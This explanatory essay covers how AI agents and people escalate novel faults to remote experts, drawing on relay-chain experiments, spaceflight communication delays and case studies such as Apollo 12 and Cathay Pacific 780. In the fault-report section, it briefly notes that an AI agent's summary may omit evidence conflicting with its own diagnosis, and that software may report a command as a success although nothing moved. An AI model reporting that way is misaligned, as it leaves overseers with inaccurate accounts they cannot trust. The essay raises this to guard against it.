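Software increasingly acts as the intermediary. An AI agent may report a problem to a coordinating agent, which summarises it for another agent, which alerts a person. Some early results suggested that such chains distort messages, as in the children's game of telephone. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) passed texts through repeated translations and found that distortion built up, often faster when the chain included more languages or models.

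Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested plain relaying, which is closer to passing on a fault report. Each message contained twelve invented facts, such as a task's owner, its deadline or a prohibited action. One model rewrote the message in full for the next, six times in a row. Zeng compared five formats, including ordinary prose; prose with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly; and JSON, a standard format for labelled data, with fixed headings.

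With a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97 per cent of the facts survived all six steps in every format. Most of the loss happened when the model first converted the message into the format. Prose with the copying instruction lost nothing. Giving the model some analysis to do at each step made the messages longer but had almost no effect on accuracy.

A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost far more. With the copying instruction, it kept 96 per cent of the facts after the first step but only 82 per cent after all six, so a message with twelve facts lost about two. In JSON, it lost 20 per cent of the facts at the first step but only another 5 per cent after that. The fixed headings apparently made the information easier to preserve once the model had entered it, though entering it was harder. Zeng suggests having a strong model write the structured message once and weaker ones pass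 it on, although the experiment did not test this combination.

The weak model's mistakes could be hard to spot because a message sometimes kept the right names and numbers but connected them wrongly. In a fault report, this might mean attaching a main-gear code to the nose gear. Counting the codes would not reveal the mistake, because none would be missing.

Zeng also replaced one correct name with a wrong one halfway through the chain. The wrong name was still there at the end in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the format, which is unsurprising because no other fact in the message indicated the right name. The error did not noticeably affect the other facts. A report can make such errors easier to catch by including facts that should agree with one another. If a summary describes "a nose-gear fault" and the attached list includes main-gear codes, a careful reader can see the conflict.

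Real systems probably relay messages less accurately than the models in these experiments, which were all instructed to reproduce the complete message. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *The PIMMUR Principles* that telling models to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may artificially raise measured accuracy. Agents at work often have to summarise, prioritise or plan, and each of these tasks makes omissions more likely. Zeng cites a test by Ao and colleagues (2026) in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 per cent over five stages of delegated work, and attributes such falls to stages that transform the content instead of copying it.

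The people at the end of the chain may not notice the loss. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) showed readers either original texts or versions that had passed through 100 AI rewrites. They conclude that the chain filters information in ways that readers may miss or even prefer. Few real chains are nearly that long, but a report's fluency is poor evidence that it is complete. A strong model told to copy exactly may well be a more reliable intermediary than a person with two telephones, but it would still have passed on the F-35 pilot's report without the temperature, which the report did not include.

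### A format for reporting a novel fault

The F-35 case and the handover studies suggest a report with six parts, each of which guards against a particular kind of loss:

1. **Raw readings.** The system gives exact codes, values and observations, with a count, before any interpretation. It can add its own diagnosis afterwards, labelled as a guess.
2. **Surroundings.** The system gives its location, the weather, what it was doing and anything unusual about the previous few hours. It fills this in every time, even when the answers seem irrelevant.
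3. **Actions and results.** The system lists what it has tried and what happened each time, including when nothing happened.
4. **Time to effect.** The system estimates when the fault will cause harm, explains what sets that limit and notes whether the holding state is stable.
5. **The question.** The system identifies the decision it needs help with.
6. **The default.** The system gives its take-back time and what it will do then if no answer has come.

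Raw readings come before the diagnosis because an expert who first reads "the nose gear is stuck" will tend to interpret the codes to fit that diagnosis. The default gives the expert a plan to object to, and a one-word reply may be enough if the expert can see that the plan is dangerous. The default also helps when the reply is late, since the expert can work out what the system has probably done by then.

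The table below shows how the F-35 pilot's first report might have looked in this format, assuming all five codes had appeared by the time of the call. The fuel deadline and the default are invented.

| Part | Report |
|---|---|
| Raw readings | Five fault codes: three nose gear, two main-gear sensors. Nose gear did not retract fully. Nose wheel now points left. |
| Surroundings | Eielson, Alaska. About 0°F on the ground. Forty minutes outside before take-off. Circling at 9,500 feet. |
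| Actions and results | Raised the gear: incomplete. Lowered it again: wheel turned left. Ran the checklists: no change. |
| Time to effect | Fuel until 13:00. Unknown whether the fault is getting worse. |
| The question | What is the safest way to land, and what could explain all five codes? |
| The default | If there is no answer by 12:40, the pilot will make a full-stop landing. |

The first few lines of this report bring together the main-gear codes and the cold, the facts that pointed to the circular. The question also matters, because asking "How can we straighten the wheel?" assumes the problem is known and invites the engineers to consider only the nose gear. Asking "What could explain all five codes?" makes it harder to ignore the two that don't fit.

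The pilot would have needed to send an update after the first touch-and-go. It could have been short, stating that the wheel was still canted, which codes were new, which had cleared, and how much fuel remained. Such an update should repeat any earlier fact that remains unexplained, because the experts will otherwise tend to focus on the latest result. It should also report any change in the holding state, which here would have included any new false reading from the right main gear.

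Software could fill in much of this form more reliably than a pilot, who may forget codes under stress, and it can attach the time and exact value of each reading. But it may lack the sensors to report its surroundings, and it may describe an action as successful because the command went through, even though nothing moved. Designers should therefore make it report the measured result of each action separately from the command. An AI agent that writes the report in its own words should attach the unedited error messages, since its summary may leave out whatever conflicts with its diagnosis.

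The format has not been tested separately. Its weakest part is probably the description of the surroundings, because designers have to guess which conditions will matter for faults they haven't imagined. Temperature is an obvious choice after the Eielson crash, but in another accident the important fact might be a recent repair, a new supplier or a software update. It helps to include a general question about what has changed since the system last worked normally.

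### Whether full data swamps the expert

But an expert under time pressure can't read everything. A space station, a robotaxi or a data centre can produce far more readings than anyone could look at. A long report may also hide the important fact among harmless ones, so that the expert misses it.

Reading takes up a large part of an expert's time, at least for simple questions. In *Nanomentoring*, Drosos, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) gave 28 experienced helpers questions about Autodesk Fusion 360 and Microsoft Word from online forums. When the helpers could answer, they took a median of 53 seconds, and spent on average about 59 per cent of that time reading the question before they began to reply. The researchers deliberately picked short, clear questions, with bodies that averaged 58 words.

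But the F-35 report above is only about 90 words long, which would take about 24 seconds to read at the 228 words a minute that Drosos and colleagues use. The pilot circled for about 50 minutes. Diagnosing a novel fault usually takes far longer than reading the report, so cutting a relevant line saves seconds but may add many minutes if the expert has to ask for it later. A slow link makes that exchange even longer.

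A clear report also saves time when it reaches the wrong person. The helpers in the study could not answer 48 per cent of the questions, and they took a median of 28 seconds to say so. An engineer who sees "main-gear sensors" in the first line can call a colleague who knows about them, but an engineer who sees only "nose gear" has no reason to.

The expert should still have access to the full data, but in layers. The expert first sees the question and the deadline, then the short report, and can open the complete log. Each line of the report should link to the readings it came from, so that the expert can check it without searching. Similarly, specialists in stroke networks usually hear a summary but can also look at the scan.

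If the on-scene system fills the short report with the readings that seem relevant to its diagnosis, the expert won't see the evidence against that diagnosis. A mechanical rule is safer, such as including every active fault code, every reading outside its normal range and every reading that changed sharply around the time of the fault, whether or not it seems connected. If that produces too many lines, the software can group them by component and give the number in each group. "Nose gear, three codes; main gear, two codes" is short enough for a telephone call and still shows the engineers that the trouble may not be confined to the nose wheel.

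## Working across a transmission delay

Even a complete report has to reach the expert, and the answer has to come back. This round trip takes a fraction of a second on Earth but can take most of an hour between Earth and Mars, so a fault may do its damage before any expert knows about it. Most research on such delays comes from crewed spaceflight.

### How long signals take

Engineers quote transmission delays either one way or as a round trip. The round trip matters more for escalation because it is the minimum time the system must wait for an answer.

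| Setting | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's remote assistance | 0.15 to 0.25 seconds | 0.3 to 0.5 seconds |
| The Moon, from distance alone | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| A near-Earth asteroid, as simulated in tests | 50 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Mars | 3.5 to 22 minutes | 7 to 44 minutes |

The figures for the Moon and Mars come from Braided Communications' *Enabling effective communication for human space exploration beyond Low Earth Orbit* (2023), a study for the European Space Agency. Digital processing adds to the delay at the Moon, and estimates for NASA's Artemis lunar missions vary. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024) estimates 4 to 14 seconds round trip. *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025) gives 4 to 12 seconds one way, or 8 to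 24 seconds round trip.

The delay also changes during a mission. On the way to Mars, it starts near zero and grows. On one possible route home, the distance to Earth would at first increase each day by eight times the distance between Earth and the Moon, adding about ten seconds a day to the one-way delay. A fixed take-back time that is reasonable early in a flight could therefore be useless later.

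Sometimes there is no link at all. The Sun blocks communication with Mars for nearly two weeks when it lies between Earth and Mars. Spacecraft also lose contact behind the Moon, although Broadband Breakfast's *Broadband from the Moon* (2026) reports that space agencies expect new technology to end communication blackouts. If a fault occurs during a blackout, a remote expert can help only if the fault can wait until the link returns.

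### What fails first

Smooth control is the first thing to fail under a transmission delay. Someone steering a machine remotely has to see an error, correct it and see the result, and delay makes every correction late. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about four metres in 0.3 seconds, before counting the operator's reaction time. Waymo avoids this problem by having its assistants advise the car instead of steering it. NASA tested remote surgery from an undersea habitat off Florida with delays of up to two seconds. *Human-in-the-Loop Operations over Time Delay* (Rader, Reagan and colleagues, 2015) reports that the surgery was not possible with delays above about one second.

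Spoken guidance tolerates more delay because the person at the scene makes the small corrections. Karasinski and colleagues cite a study in which experts talked untrained people through taking ultrasound images. A one-way delay of 2.5 seconds did not affect the experts' ability to get usable images.

As the delay grows, conversation is the next thing to fail. During an Apollo 16 moonwalk, ground controllers noticed loose straps on one astronaut's tool harness and told his partner to fix them before they caught on something. Parisi and colleagues argue that a round trip of 5 to 14 seconds could make such warnings too late. They also describe a more dangerous exchange on Apollo 13, when controllers believed a failing fuel cell had only 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module and save the navigation data, although transferring the data normally took about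 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedure as they went, while the crew repeated the steps back and asked questions.

The number of exchanges that fit into the time available gives a rough idea of whether this kind of help is possible:

exchanges = time to effect / (round trip + time to speak, think and act)

Eighteen minutes would allow at most 77 exchanges with a 14-second round trip, and none with a 40-minute round trip. Even with the shorter delay, the actual number would be far lower because people also need time to speak and work.

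Even short delays can make conversation awkward. Braided Communications had six pairs of volunteers talk through simulated space emergencies with one-way delays of 3 to 25 seconds. The volunteers rated conversations with delays under 10 seconds worse than those with delays of about 15 seconds. The company suspects that people keep talking normally when the delay is short, and so interrupt each other. This is weak evidence, because six pairs are too few for a statistical test and the company sells a tool for delayed conversation. In *Fly Me to the Moon*, Dev, Moody and colleagues (2025) had 35 people hold weekly video calls with a relative. Every delay from 4 to 12 seconds reduced the quality of communication.

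Joint diagnosis can work over longer delays if the fault develops slowly. In June 2024, five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it approached the space station. The crew manually held the capsule 200 metres away while mission teams ran test firings, which recovered four of the thrusters. Wu's 2025 talk *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot* uses this as an example of controllers devising plans in real time. If every test had needed a 40-minute exchange, the crew would have had to hold position for hours or diagnose the thrusters alone.

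When even that is too slow, the experts can help only with tasks that can wait, such as planning a repair or studying a gradual trend. Parisi and colleagues suggest that crews would have to make some urgent decisions alone once the round-trip delay reaches one to five minutes, and run the vehicle themselves at around ten minutes. They call these thresholds notional because they had no mission data for delays longer than Apollo's.

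### Cooling Loop A in orbit and on the way to Mars

The cooling failure on the space station in December 2013 lasted for days, but the team made many of the most important decisions in the first half hour. The pump had stopped because the fluid in Cooling Loop A was too cold. Equipment could overheat while the pump was off, but if the pump ran while the valve was stuck, the cold fluid could freeze a heat exchanger and cause an ammonia leak. The team had to restart the pump quickly and also notice that the restart had not made the loop safe.

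Parisi and colleagues reconstructed the failure and then worked out how it might unfold on a ship to Mars, with a crew of four and a delay of 20 minutes each way. The table compares the two versions. Message arrival times follow from the delay.

| Time after shutdown | Space station, 2013 | On the way to Mars |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Controllers assess the failure, and the crew carries on with its normal work. | The crew has to make sense of about 30 alarms. |
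| Within minutes | One controller starts the procedure to restart the pump. Others decide what to switch off or move to backup cooling. | Two astronauts restart the pump, one checking the other's work. The other two decide what to switch off or move. |
| 20 minutes | Controllers are still following live readings. | The first alarms reach Earth. |
| 30 minutes | Controllers see that the loop is still too cold and begin testing the valve. Engineers look up its history. | The crew has to notice the cold loop and test the valve. |
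| 40 minutes | Controllers and engineers continue the diagnosis together. | The earliest possible reply to the first alarms arrives. |
| 70 minutes | The diagnosis continues. | The earliest possible advice based on the 30-minute readings arrives. |
| Following days | Shifts work around the clock for 12 days, and astronauts replace the pump module. | Earth helps with analysis and planning, but can't talk the crew through a spacewalk step by step. |

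Recognising the failure, starting the pump, protecting the equipment and suspecting the valve all happen within the first 40-minute round trip, so advice from Earth could not affect them. Ground experts are more useful afterwards, partly because only they have the valve's manufacturing records and operating history.

This optimistic projection, made on paper, assumes that in the first two hours the crew correctly identifies the valve and restarts the pump in time. Parisi and colleagues conclude that the incident would overwhelm a small crew with work, since the astronauts would also have to keep Earth informed. They recommend simulating this kind of failure with a realistic delay.

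Some of this work would be easier for software, which can read 30 alarms at once and restart a pump while it switches off equipment. Both tasks have known procedures. The valve would be harder, because the software would have to detect that the loop had stayed cold after a command that should have warmed it. If it assumed the valve had worked, it could keep pumping fluid cold enough to cause the leak.

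### Why controllers would not command in the blind

In 2013, ground controllers sent most of the commands. According to Parisi and colleagues, controllers would not "command in the blind" on the way to Mars, that is, change the vehicle's condition based on old data and without immediate feedback.

Suppose controllers on Earth see that the pump is off and the equipment is heating up, so they send a command to restart the pump. Their readings are already 20 minutes old, and the command takes another 20 minutes to arrive. By then, the crew may have found the stuck valve and stopped the pump again to protect the heat exchanger, in which case the command would restart it. The controllers would not see the mistake for another 20 minutes, and their correction would take 20 more to arrive. Unless someone on board intervened, the pump would run for 40 minutes when it should be off.

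Remote testing would also be slow. An engineer who wants to test a valve sends a command, checks the result and decides what to try next. Ten such tests would take at least six hours and 40 minutes.

In *Decision Freshness Boundaries Under Delayed Supervision in Lunar Surface Operations*, Figueroa (2026) uses "decision freshness" to mean whether delayed advice is still valid when someone acts on it. Freshness depends on both the age of the data and how fast the situation changes. Controllers could safely command Cassini in safe mode using readings more than an hour old, because little on the spacecraft was likely to change before the command arrived. A good holding state therefore keeps the expert's advice valid as well as giving the expert time to respond.

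If the situation is changing quickly, it is safer for experts on Earth to send advice that someone on board can check against current readings. Software can make this check too, but only if the message specifies the conditions under which the advice applies.

### Experiments with delayed communication

Crews usually manage routine work despite long delays. Rader and colleagues report that the crew of one undersea mission performed more than 340 exploration tasks with and without a simulated Mars delay of 20 minutes each way. The crew finished about as many tasks with the delay as without it, and took about as long. On a later mission with a 50-second delay, the crew completed all its normal activities, but communication broke down in simulated emergencies with delays of five and ten minutes.

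A likely reason is that written procedures can replace much of the conversation in routine work. *Space-to-Ground Communication for Columbus* analysed about half a year of voice traffic with the station's European laboratory. It found that 36 per cent of the procedures studied required people to talk, but that better procedures and equipment could avoid almost all of this conversation. Unplanned situations were the main exception.

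The study closest to real operations took place on the space station. *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes ten tasks carried out by three astronauts and 18 ground staff, four of them with a 50-second delay each way. According to a summary by Karasinski and colleagues, a companion paper by Kintz and colleagues found that well-being and communication quality were significantly worse in the delayed tasks. Participants also linked the delay to stress and frustration.

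These results come from the participants' own ratings, and the tasks differed between conditions. For example, the crew replaced broken life-support equipment when there was no delay, but broken research equipment when there was one. The experiment delayed voice, text and video but not the station's telemetry, so controllers could still see live readings. It did not include an emergency, and the astronauts said future studies needed more complex and urgent tasks. The study therefore gives good evidence that even a modest delay bothers experienced crews, but little evidence about whether they could solve a novel fault.

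*Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, tested equipment failures and medical emergencies. In 2012, crews of four worked through a two-hour schedule in a mock spacecraft in Houston, supported by eight flight controllers. All were experienced astronauts or controllers. The study mainly compared one-way delays of 50 and 300 seconds, with five runs at each delay for each set of tools.

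Crews' average workload rose from 3.25 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale when the delay increased and they used tools like those on the space station. It did not rise when they had text messages, a shared display of each procedure and software that diagnosed faults. Crews completed about one fewer task at the longer delay with either set of tools. The controllers' workload appeared to rise with the delay in both cases, and some said that the new tools gave them more to monitor. Each crew used the old tools first and later repeated the scenarios with the new ones, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

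In Ute Fischer and Kathleen Mosier's 2014 laboratory study, as summarised by Karasinski and colleagues, teams took significantly longer to repair system failures when messages were delayed. The difference was concentrated in teams that used voice. The data also suggested that teams without a delay may have been more prone to incorrect repairs. Perhaps waiting gave people time to think, but the finding is too tentative to justify recommending delay as a precaution.

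*Meeting the Challenge of Transmission Delay* (Mosier and Fischer, 2023) reports a later experiment in which 24 teams of three worked on a simulated life-support failure by voice or text. Some teams were trained in a message protocol, which helped them keep a shared understanding and split information between messages less often, but did not reduce miscommunication. In mission simulations, trained crews rated their communication with the ground as highly on days with a delay as on days without one, while untrained crews rated it considerably lower on delayed days.

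The delay affects the experts as well. Diamond, Leon and de León (2025), in *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance*, studied mission controllers during a 21-day simulated mission. With real-time communication, the controllers completed every task and made errors on one task form. With a delay of 20 minutes each way, they left 12.5 per cent of the normal tasks and 33.3 per cent of the abnormal ones incomplete, and made errors on six forms. This was an exploratory study of one mission, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

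Researchers have hardly tested the cases that matter most for novel faults. In their preliminary review, Parisi and colleagues found 22 suitable papers reporting 32 experiments. Only one experiment used a delay in the range expected at the Moon, and it involved drone pilots and air traffic controllers. Four papers studied problem-solving with a Mars-like delay, but all four used five minutes one way, and the maximum is 22 minutes.

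The 2025 update by Karasinski and colleagues covered 52 studies, but only 15 were both relevant to spaceflight and focused on the effects of delay. Only two of those 15 examined lunar delays. In *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space*, Upasani, Mosonyi and colleagues (2025) describe a planned laboratory test of delays from 0 to 12 seconds. They argue that results from Mars-like delays do not apply to the Moon, where ground staff may still be able to guide a crew in real time, though with more effort.

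Almost all these studies used small crews and scripted tasks. The organisers knew what had failed and what the right repair was, whereas nobody knows either at the start of a novel fault. The crews were also people, so findings about frustration, memory or interrupted speech are weak evidence of how software would perform, though the people answering its questions would still have some of the same difficulties.

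### Keeping a delayed exchange in order

In Mosier and Fischer's early simulations, students playing an astronaut and an engineer sat in neighbouring rooms, and each message took five minutes to arrive. San Francisco State University's *Researchers develop NASA protocols for time-delay challenges* describes two common mistakes. People sent a second message before the first reply arrived, then could not tell which message the reply answered. They also forgot when they had sent a message. After about six minutes, some assumed it was lost and sent it again, although no reply could have arrived for at least ten minutes.

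The remedies are simple:

- **Number each topic.** A reply marked "topic 3" can't be mistaken for an answer to topic 4.
- **Give the time sent and the earliest possible reply time.** With a five-minute delay, a message sent at 10:00 can't receive an answer before 10:10.
- **Put related questions in one message.** Five questions sent one after another, each waiting for the last answer, take at least 50 minutes. Sent together, they take at least ten.
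- **Include everything the expert needs.** A missing serial number can add a whole round trip.

A system also needs the earliest reply time to decide when to stop waiting. Until an answer could have arrived, silence is not evidence that none is coming. If signals take 20 minutes each way, even an immediate reply would take 40 minutes, so a system would be wrong to treat half an hour of silence as a bad sign.

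Text is often better than voice for this kind of exchange. Crew members in the experiment by Frank and colleagues liked being able to reread messages, whereas spoken instructions arrived while they were busy with something else. Voice can still be useful. The crew on the undersea mission with a 50-second delay found that voice and text complemented each other, though they preferred text for non-urgent matters.

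Intermediaries may be a bigger problem when messages are delayed. Karasinski and colleagues cite a simulation in which messages passed through a network of people. Four of five messages reached their destination without a delay, but only one of five did when each transmission took 180 seconds. These samples are very small.

The on-scene system can keep diagnosing while it waits, but if it changes something, the expert's reply may no longer apply. To reduce this problem, it can tell the expert what it plans to test and what it will leave alone. For example, a crew might report that it will inspect the pump's wiring but won't move the valve before 11:00. If it has to move the valve sooner, it should send an update immediately. The expert can then prepare advice for both valve positions.

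Software can number its messages and track reply times, but the expert still needs to see those numbers and times, especially when returning to an exchange after an hour of other work. The expert should likewise state which readings the advice relies on. Members of simulated crews told Karasinski and colleagues in interviews that they ignored messages from the ground that were outdated or irrelevant to their current task. Ignoring outdated advice is sensible, but a crew or program needs a way to tell whether advice is outdated.

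Michigan State University's *NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure* (2026) reports that delay also disrupts "collective attention", the researchers' term for team members in different places concentrating on the same issue at the same time. They recommend clear, simple messages and training before the mission. The results come partly from a computer model that extended a small set of simulations, so the results support these methods but do not measure how well each one works.

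### Conditional instructions

An expert can save further round trips by sending instructions for several possible results at once, in the form "if you see X, do Y". The on-scene system then chooses between them using current readings. For the cooling failure, a simplified and invented message might read:

1. These instructions apply only if the pump is running and nobody has moved the valve since 10:00.
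2. Command the valve to bypass the cooling completely, then watch the temperature for ten minutes.
3. If the loop warms as expected, leave the pump running and send the readings.
4. If the loop stays cold, treat the valve as stuck. Stop the pump and protect the most important equipment with the backup loop.
5. If the temperature sensors disagree or anything else happens, stop the test, return to the agreed holding state and send all the readings.

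The first line protects against stale advice. The last line is essential for a novel fault, because the expert can't foresee every result. Without it, the system might choose the closest listed result even if it doesn't fit.

If a round trip takes 40 minutes, three tests that each depend on the expert's response to the last need at least two hours of transmission. A single conditional message covering all three needs only one round trip. But the number of possible outcomes grows quickly. If each test has two possible results, three tests have eight combinations and ten have 1,024. It is therefore sensible to plan only two or three steps ahead, unless many branches lead to the same action.

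Conditions should refer to things the system can measure. "If the valve seems sluggish" may be clear to an engineer, but software needs a reading, a limit and a length of time. Software will also act when a broken sensor makes a condition appear true, so instructions for actions that are hard to reverse should require two different kinds of evidence to agree, such as the valve's reported position and the temperature of the fluid beyond it.

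Writing conditional instructions takes the expert longer than answering one question. The extra work is usually worthwhile for Mars, where it may save 40 minutes, but rarely for a robotaxi assistant, who can see the result of the first instruction almost immediately.

### NASA's onboard tools for anomaly response

Conditional instructions don't help with decisions the crew must make before the experts' first reply arrives. For those, the crew needs some of the experts' knowledge and analysis on board. The fault-diagnosis software in the experiment by Frank and colleagues was an early version of this idea, identifying the source of a failure and recommending a procedure. One crew member finished the procedure before the ground team confirmed that it was the right one. But for a novel fault, there is no existing procedure for the software to recommend.

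In a 2025 talk, Wu described a current project for NASA's Mars Campaign Office to develop and demonstrate technology for crew-led anomaly response. Wu listed systems that can solve unanticipated, novel problems as the main outstanding challenge, and warned that automation can add to a crew's workload in abnormal situations if its designers have not considered how people will use it.

In January 2026, NASA asked American organisations what they could offer. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions* (2026), the agency is interested in AI that can:

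- detect anomalies from live readings and other data;
- suggest possible causes and estimate how uncertain they are;
- predict what else will fail and how soon;
- write new response procedures and check them;
- explain its findings to a crew under pressure.

Together these cover most of what the ground team did in the first hours of the cooling failure. Predicting how soon harm will follow would also give the time to effect. NASA wants methods that combine physical models of the equipment with machine learning, and that still work with limited computing power, incomplete data and a vehicle whose configuration changes.

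The request was for planning only and did not offer a contract. NASA is evaluating candidate technologies with simulated data, test equipment and data from space station systems, including power distribution, urine processing and carbon dioxide removal. Engineers can use past data to test whether a tool would have recognised a fault they now understand. Passing such a test is weaker evidence that the tool could diagnose a new fault. A procedure the tool writes for a new fault would be even harder to check, because nobody would have carried it out before.

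## What remote experts contribute and how their advice fails

Once a report arrives, the expert must work out what is wrong and recommend something the on-scene system can do. Experts may know how a part behaved in a test years earlier, and they can investigate while the crew or software keeps the system safe. Their advice can fail because they lack a fact, as the F-35 engineers did. It can also fail when everyone has the same facts but misinterprets them in the same way.

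### How mission control diagnoses a fault

Mission control has more than 80 experts, and most controllers watch a single subsystem. A power failure can therefore look like a stopped pump to the cooling controller and a silent radio to the communications controller.

Controllers work out what the fault is mainly by listening. According to Wu and colleagues, a controller can open another subsystem's data, but the display gives no cue that something relevant is there. Instead, controllers follow "voice loops", audio channels that each carry one group's conversation. A space station controller monitors more than a dozen at once.

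Wu and colleagues retell an observation from the Space Shuttle era, in which a controller noticed an abrupt change in her readings. She listened to the voice loops to learn whether the crew had noticed anything or other controllers had seen something odd in their systems. She warned a colleague monitoring a related system, then discussed possible causes with her support staff in the back room.

She was checking whether one cause could explain several symptoms, and whether anything outside her own data confirmed it. Controllers also need to know how soon a fault will take effect and what the next, worse failure would be. Slides by Van Cise, a NASA flight director, include preparing for the "next worse case failure" in controllers' training. On Apollo 16, while engineers studied the faulty engine steering, mission control had the command module stay close to the lunar module so that the crew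 could head home if the landing was cancelled.

The order of these questions depends on the fault. After the explosion on Apollo 13, controllers first checked whether their instruments were wrong. When they realised that the failure was real and urgent, they began cutting power use while they worked out how long the remaining supply would last. A separate team looked for the cause. Engineers had written a plan several years earlier for using the lunar module as a lifeboat, but it covered a much shorter period than the crew needed, so controllers had to rework it.

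Wu and colleagues classified the steps that controllers took in five Apollo faults and the station's cooling failure. Most of the diagnoses alternated between gathering data and narrowing the possible causes. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research that found that narrowing the options too soon causes problems if nobody reconsiders them as new evidence arrives. The EVA 23 team made this mistake with the drink bag. The classification is based on transcripts and mission reports, which may leave out much of what the controllers were thinking.

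Even a correct diagnosis can lead to bad advice. About four hours before Apollo 14's planned descent to the Moon, controllers noticed that the lander's computer had received an abort command that nobody had sent. They traced it to the abort switch, which was probably contaminated with metal. Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then wrote a procedure to make the computer ignore the command. The lander crashed several times when the teams tested the procedure in simulators, so they corrected it before the crew used it to land.

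### Apollo 12's lightning strike

Lightning struck Apollo 12 at 36.5 and 52 seconds after launch. Alarms indicated that the whole electrical system had failed, and then the main navigation system. Controllers on the ground lost their normal data, so the crew read out the warnings by radio. The controllers found that the power system was still working, but they still suspected a fault in it.

Within a few minutes, John Aaron, the controller responsible for electrical power, recognised the pattern in the scrambled numbers. By chance, he had seen it in an earlier test of the signal conditioning equipment, which converts sensor readings into a form that the spacecraft can display and transmit. The equipment needed a different power source, so mission control told the crew to move one switch to its secondary position, and the readings came back at once.

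A problem in a single box could explain the nonsensical readings, even though the symptoms looked like dozens of failures. Aaron's advice was also easy to test because moving the switch was reversible and its effect would show immediately. If he had been wrong, the crew would have lost only a few seconds.

The advice still depended on someone knowing where to find the switch, which was obscure even to some of the astronauts and flight controllers. The astronaut Alan Bean knew where it was. Advice that names a part the on-scene system can't identify is not yet usable, even if the diagnosis is good.

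Luck played a part, but NASA had made such luck more likely. According to NASA, the specialists who evaluated Apollo missions generally had experience with one system from its first design through development and testing. They had therefore seen many oddities that never reached a manual. The weakness of this arrangement is that only one person may remember an important fact, and that person has to be on duty or within reach.

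Apollo 15 also depended on one engineer's knowledge, but the ground team had time to test his theory. A light showed that the main engine was receiving a command to fire, although nobody had sent one. Gary Johnson, a young electrical engineer in the support room, suggested that something loose had shorted a switch that contained braided wire. If he was wrong, the engine might fire unexpectedly. The ground team designed a test burn to show whether the short was in that switch, and the crew continued the mission only after it succeeded.

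Software could do some of this recognition better than people. A program could compare scrambled readings with every recorded test in seconds, whether or not the right engineer was on shift. But this would work only if someone had kept the test data and noted what caused the pattern. The program would also need a way to reject the closest match when it isn't a good one, because its confidence could be misleading for the same reasons a classifier's can.

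### Cathay Pacific flight 780

On April 13, 2010, Cathay Pacific flight 780, an Airbus A330, left Surabaya in Indonesia for Hong Kong with 322 people on board. The crew asked for expert advice twice, hours before the emergency, but the advice did not prevent it. Hong Kong's Civil Aviation Department investigated and published its final report in 2013.

During the climb, the pilots noticed small fluctuations in the right engine's pressure ratio, a measure of its thrust. The left engine's reading fluctuated too, but less. When the aircraft levelled off, the pilots received a warning that the right engine's control system had a fault and that the engine might respond slowly. They called the airline's maintenance control. The other engine readings were normal, and both sides judged it safe to continue.

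The warning came back more than an hour later, this time with an instruction to avoid rapid thrust changes. The pilots called the engineers again, and together they reached the same conclusion. About two hours after that, as the aircraft descended towards Hong Kong, both engines began to fail. The right engine ran below its normal idle speed, while the left stuck at roughly 70 per cent of its maximum speed and the pilots could not reduce its thrust. They had to land at about 230 knots, far faster than normal. Everyone survived, although dozens were injured in the evacuation.

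The fuel from Surabaya contained tiny spheres of absorbent polymer. They had come from filters in the airport's refuelling equipment after salt water got into the fuel supply. The spheres gradually jammed the valves that control how much fuel each engine receives.

The engineers could consider the warnings and the engine readings, but no reading showed what was in the fuel. An engine in steady cruise needs nearly the same amount of fuel from minute to minute, so a sticking valve can seem to work almost normally until the pilot asks for a large change in thrust. Normal temperatures and pressures were therefore good evidence that the engines would keep running, but much weaker evidence that they would slow down when the aircraft had to land.

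The best clue was that both engines were fluctuating. The engines have separate valves and control computers, but they burn fuel from the same delivery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each engine independently develops such a fluctuation on one flight in 1,000. Both would then fluctuate by chance on one flight in a million. If bad fuel affects one flight in 100,000 and nearly always disturbs both engines, it is about ten times as likely an explanation as two separate faults. This argument is weaker if ordinary conditions, such as rough air, can also make both readings fluctuate a little.

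The correct diagnosis was not obvious, because neither warning required the pilots to land and fluctuations with otherwise normal readings usually have a less dangerous cause. But the engineers could probably have given better advice without identifying the fuel as the cause. They could have asked what the two engines had in common, recommended a nearer airport if the warning returned, and helped the pilots prepare for an engine that would not respond. An earlier landing would also have required thrust changes, but less material would probably have built up in the valves by then.

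The agreement between the pilots and the engineers was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because both were interpreting the same incomplete readings and could make the same mistake. A second opinion is most useful when it draws on different evidence. Here, that evidence might have come from asking Surabaya about the fuel or checking other aircraft that had refuelled there.

### Medical advice in flight

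Doctors who advise flight crews also deal mostly with cases where the flight continues. *In-Flight Medical Events on Commercial Airline Flights* (Alves, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) covers 77,790 cases from 2022 and 2023 in which crews from 84 airlines consulted a ground-based medical centre. That was one case for every 212 flights. About 1,300 of the cases, or 1.7 per cent, led to a diversion.

Neurological problems accounted for 41 per cent of diversions and cardiovascular ones for 27 per cent. A suspected stroke raised the odds of diversion about 20-fold, and an acute cardiac emergency raised them about eightfold. These figures are consistent with crews and doctors diverting mostly for conditions that need urgent hospital treatment. The diversion rate alone isn't enough to judge the quality of the advice, because it doesn't measure how many patients should have landed sooner or could have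 safely continued.

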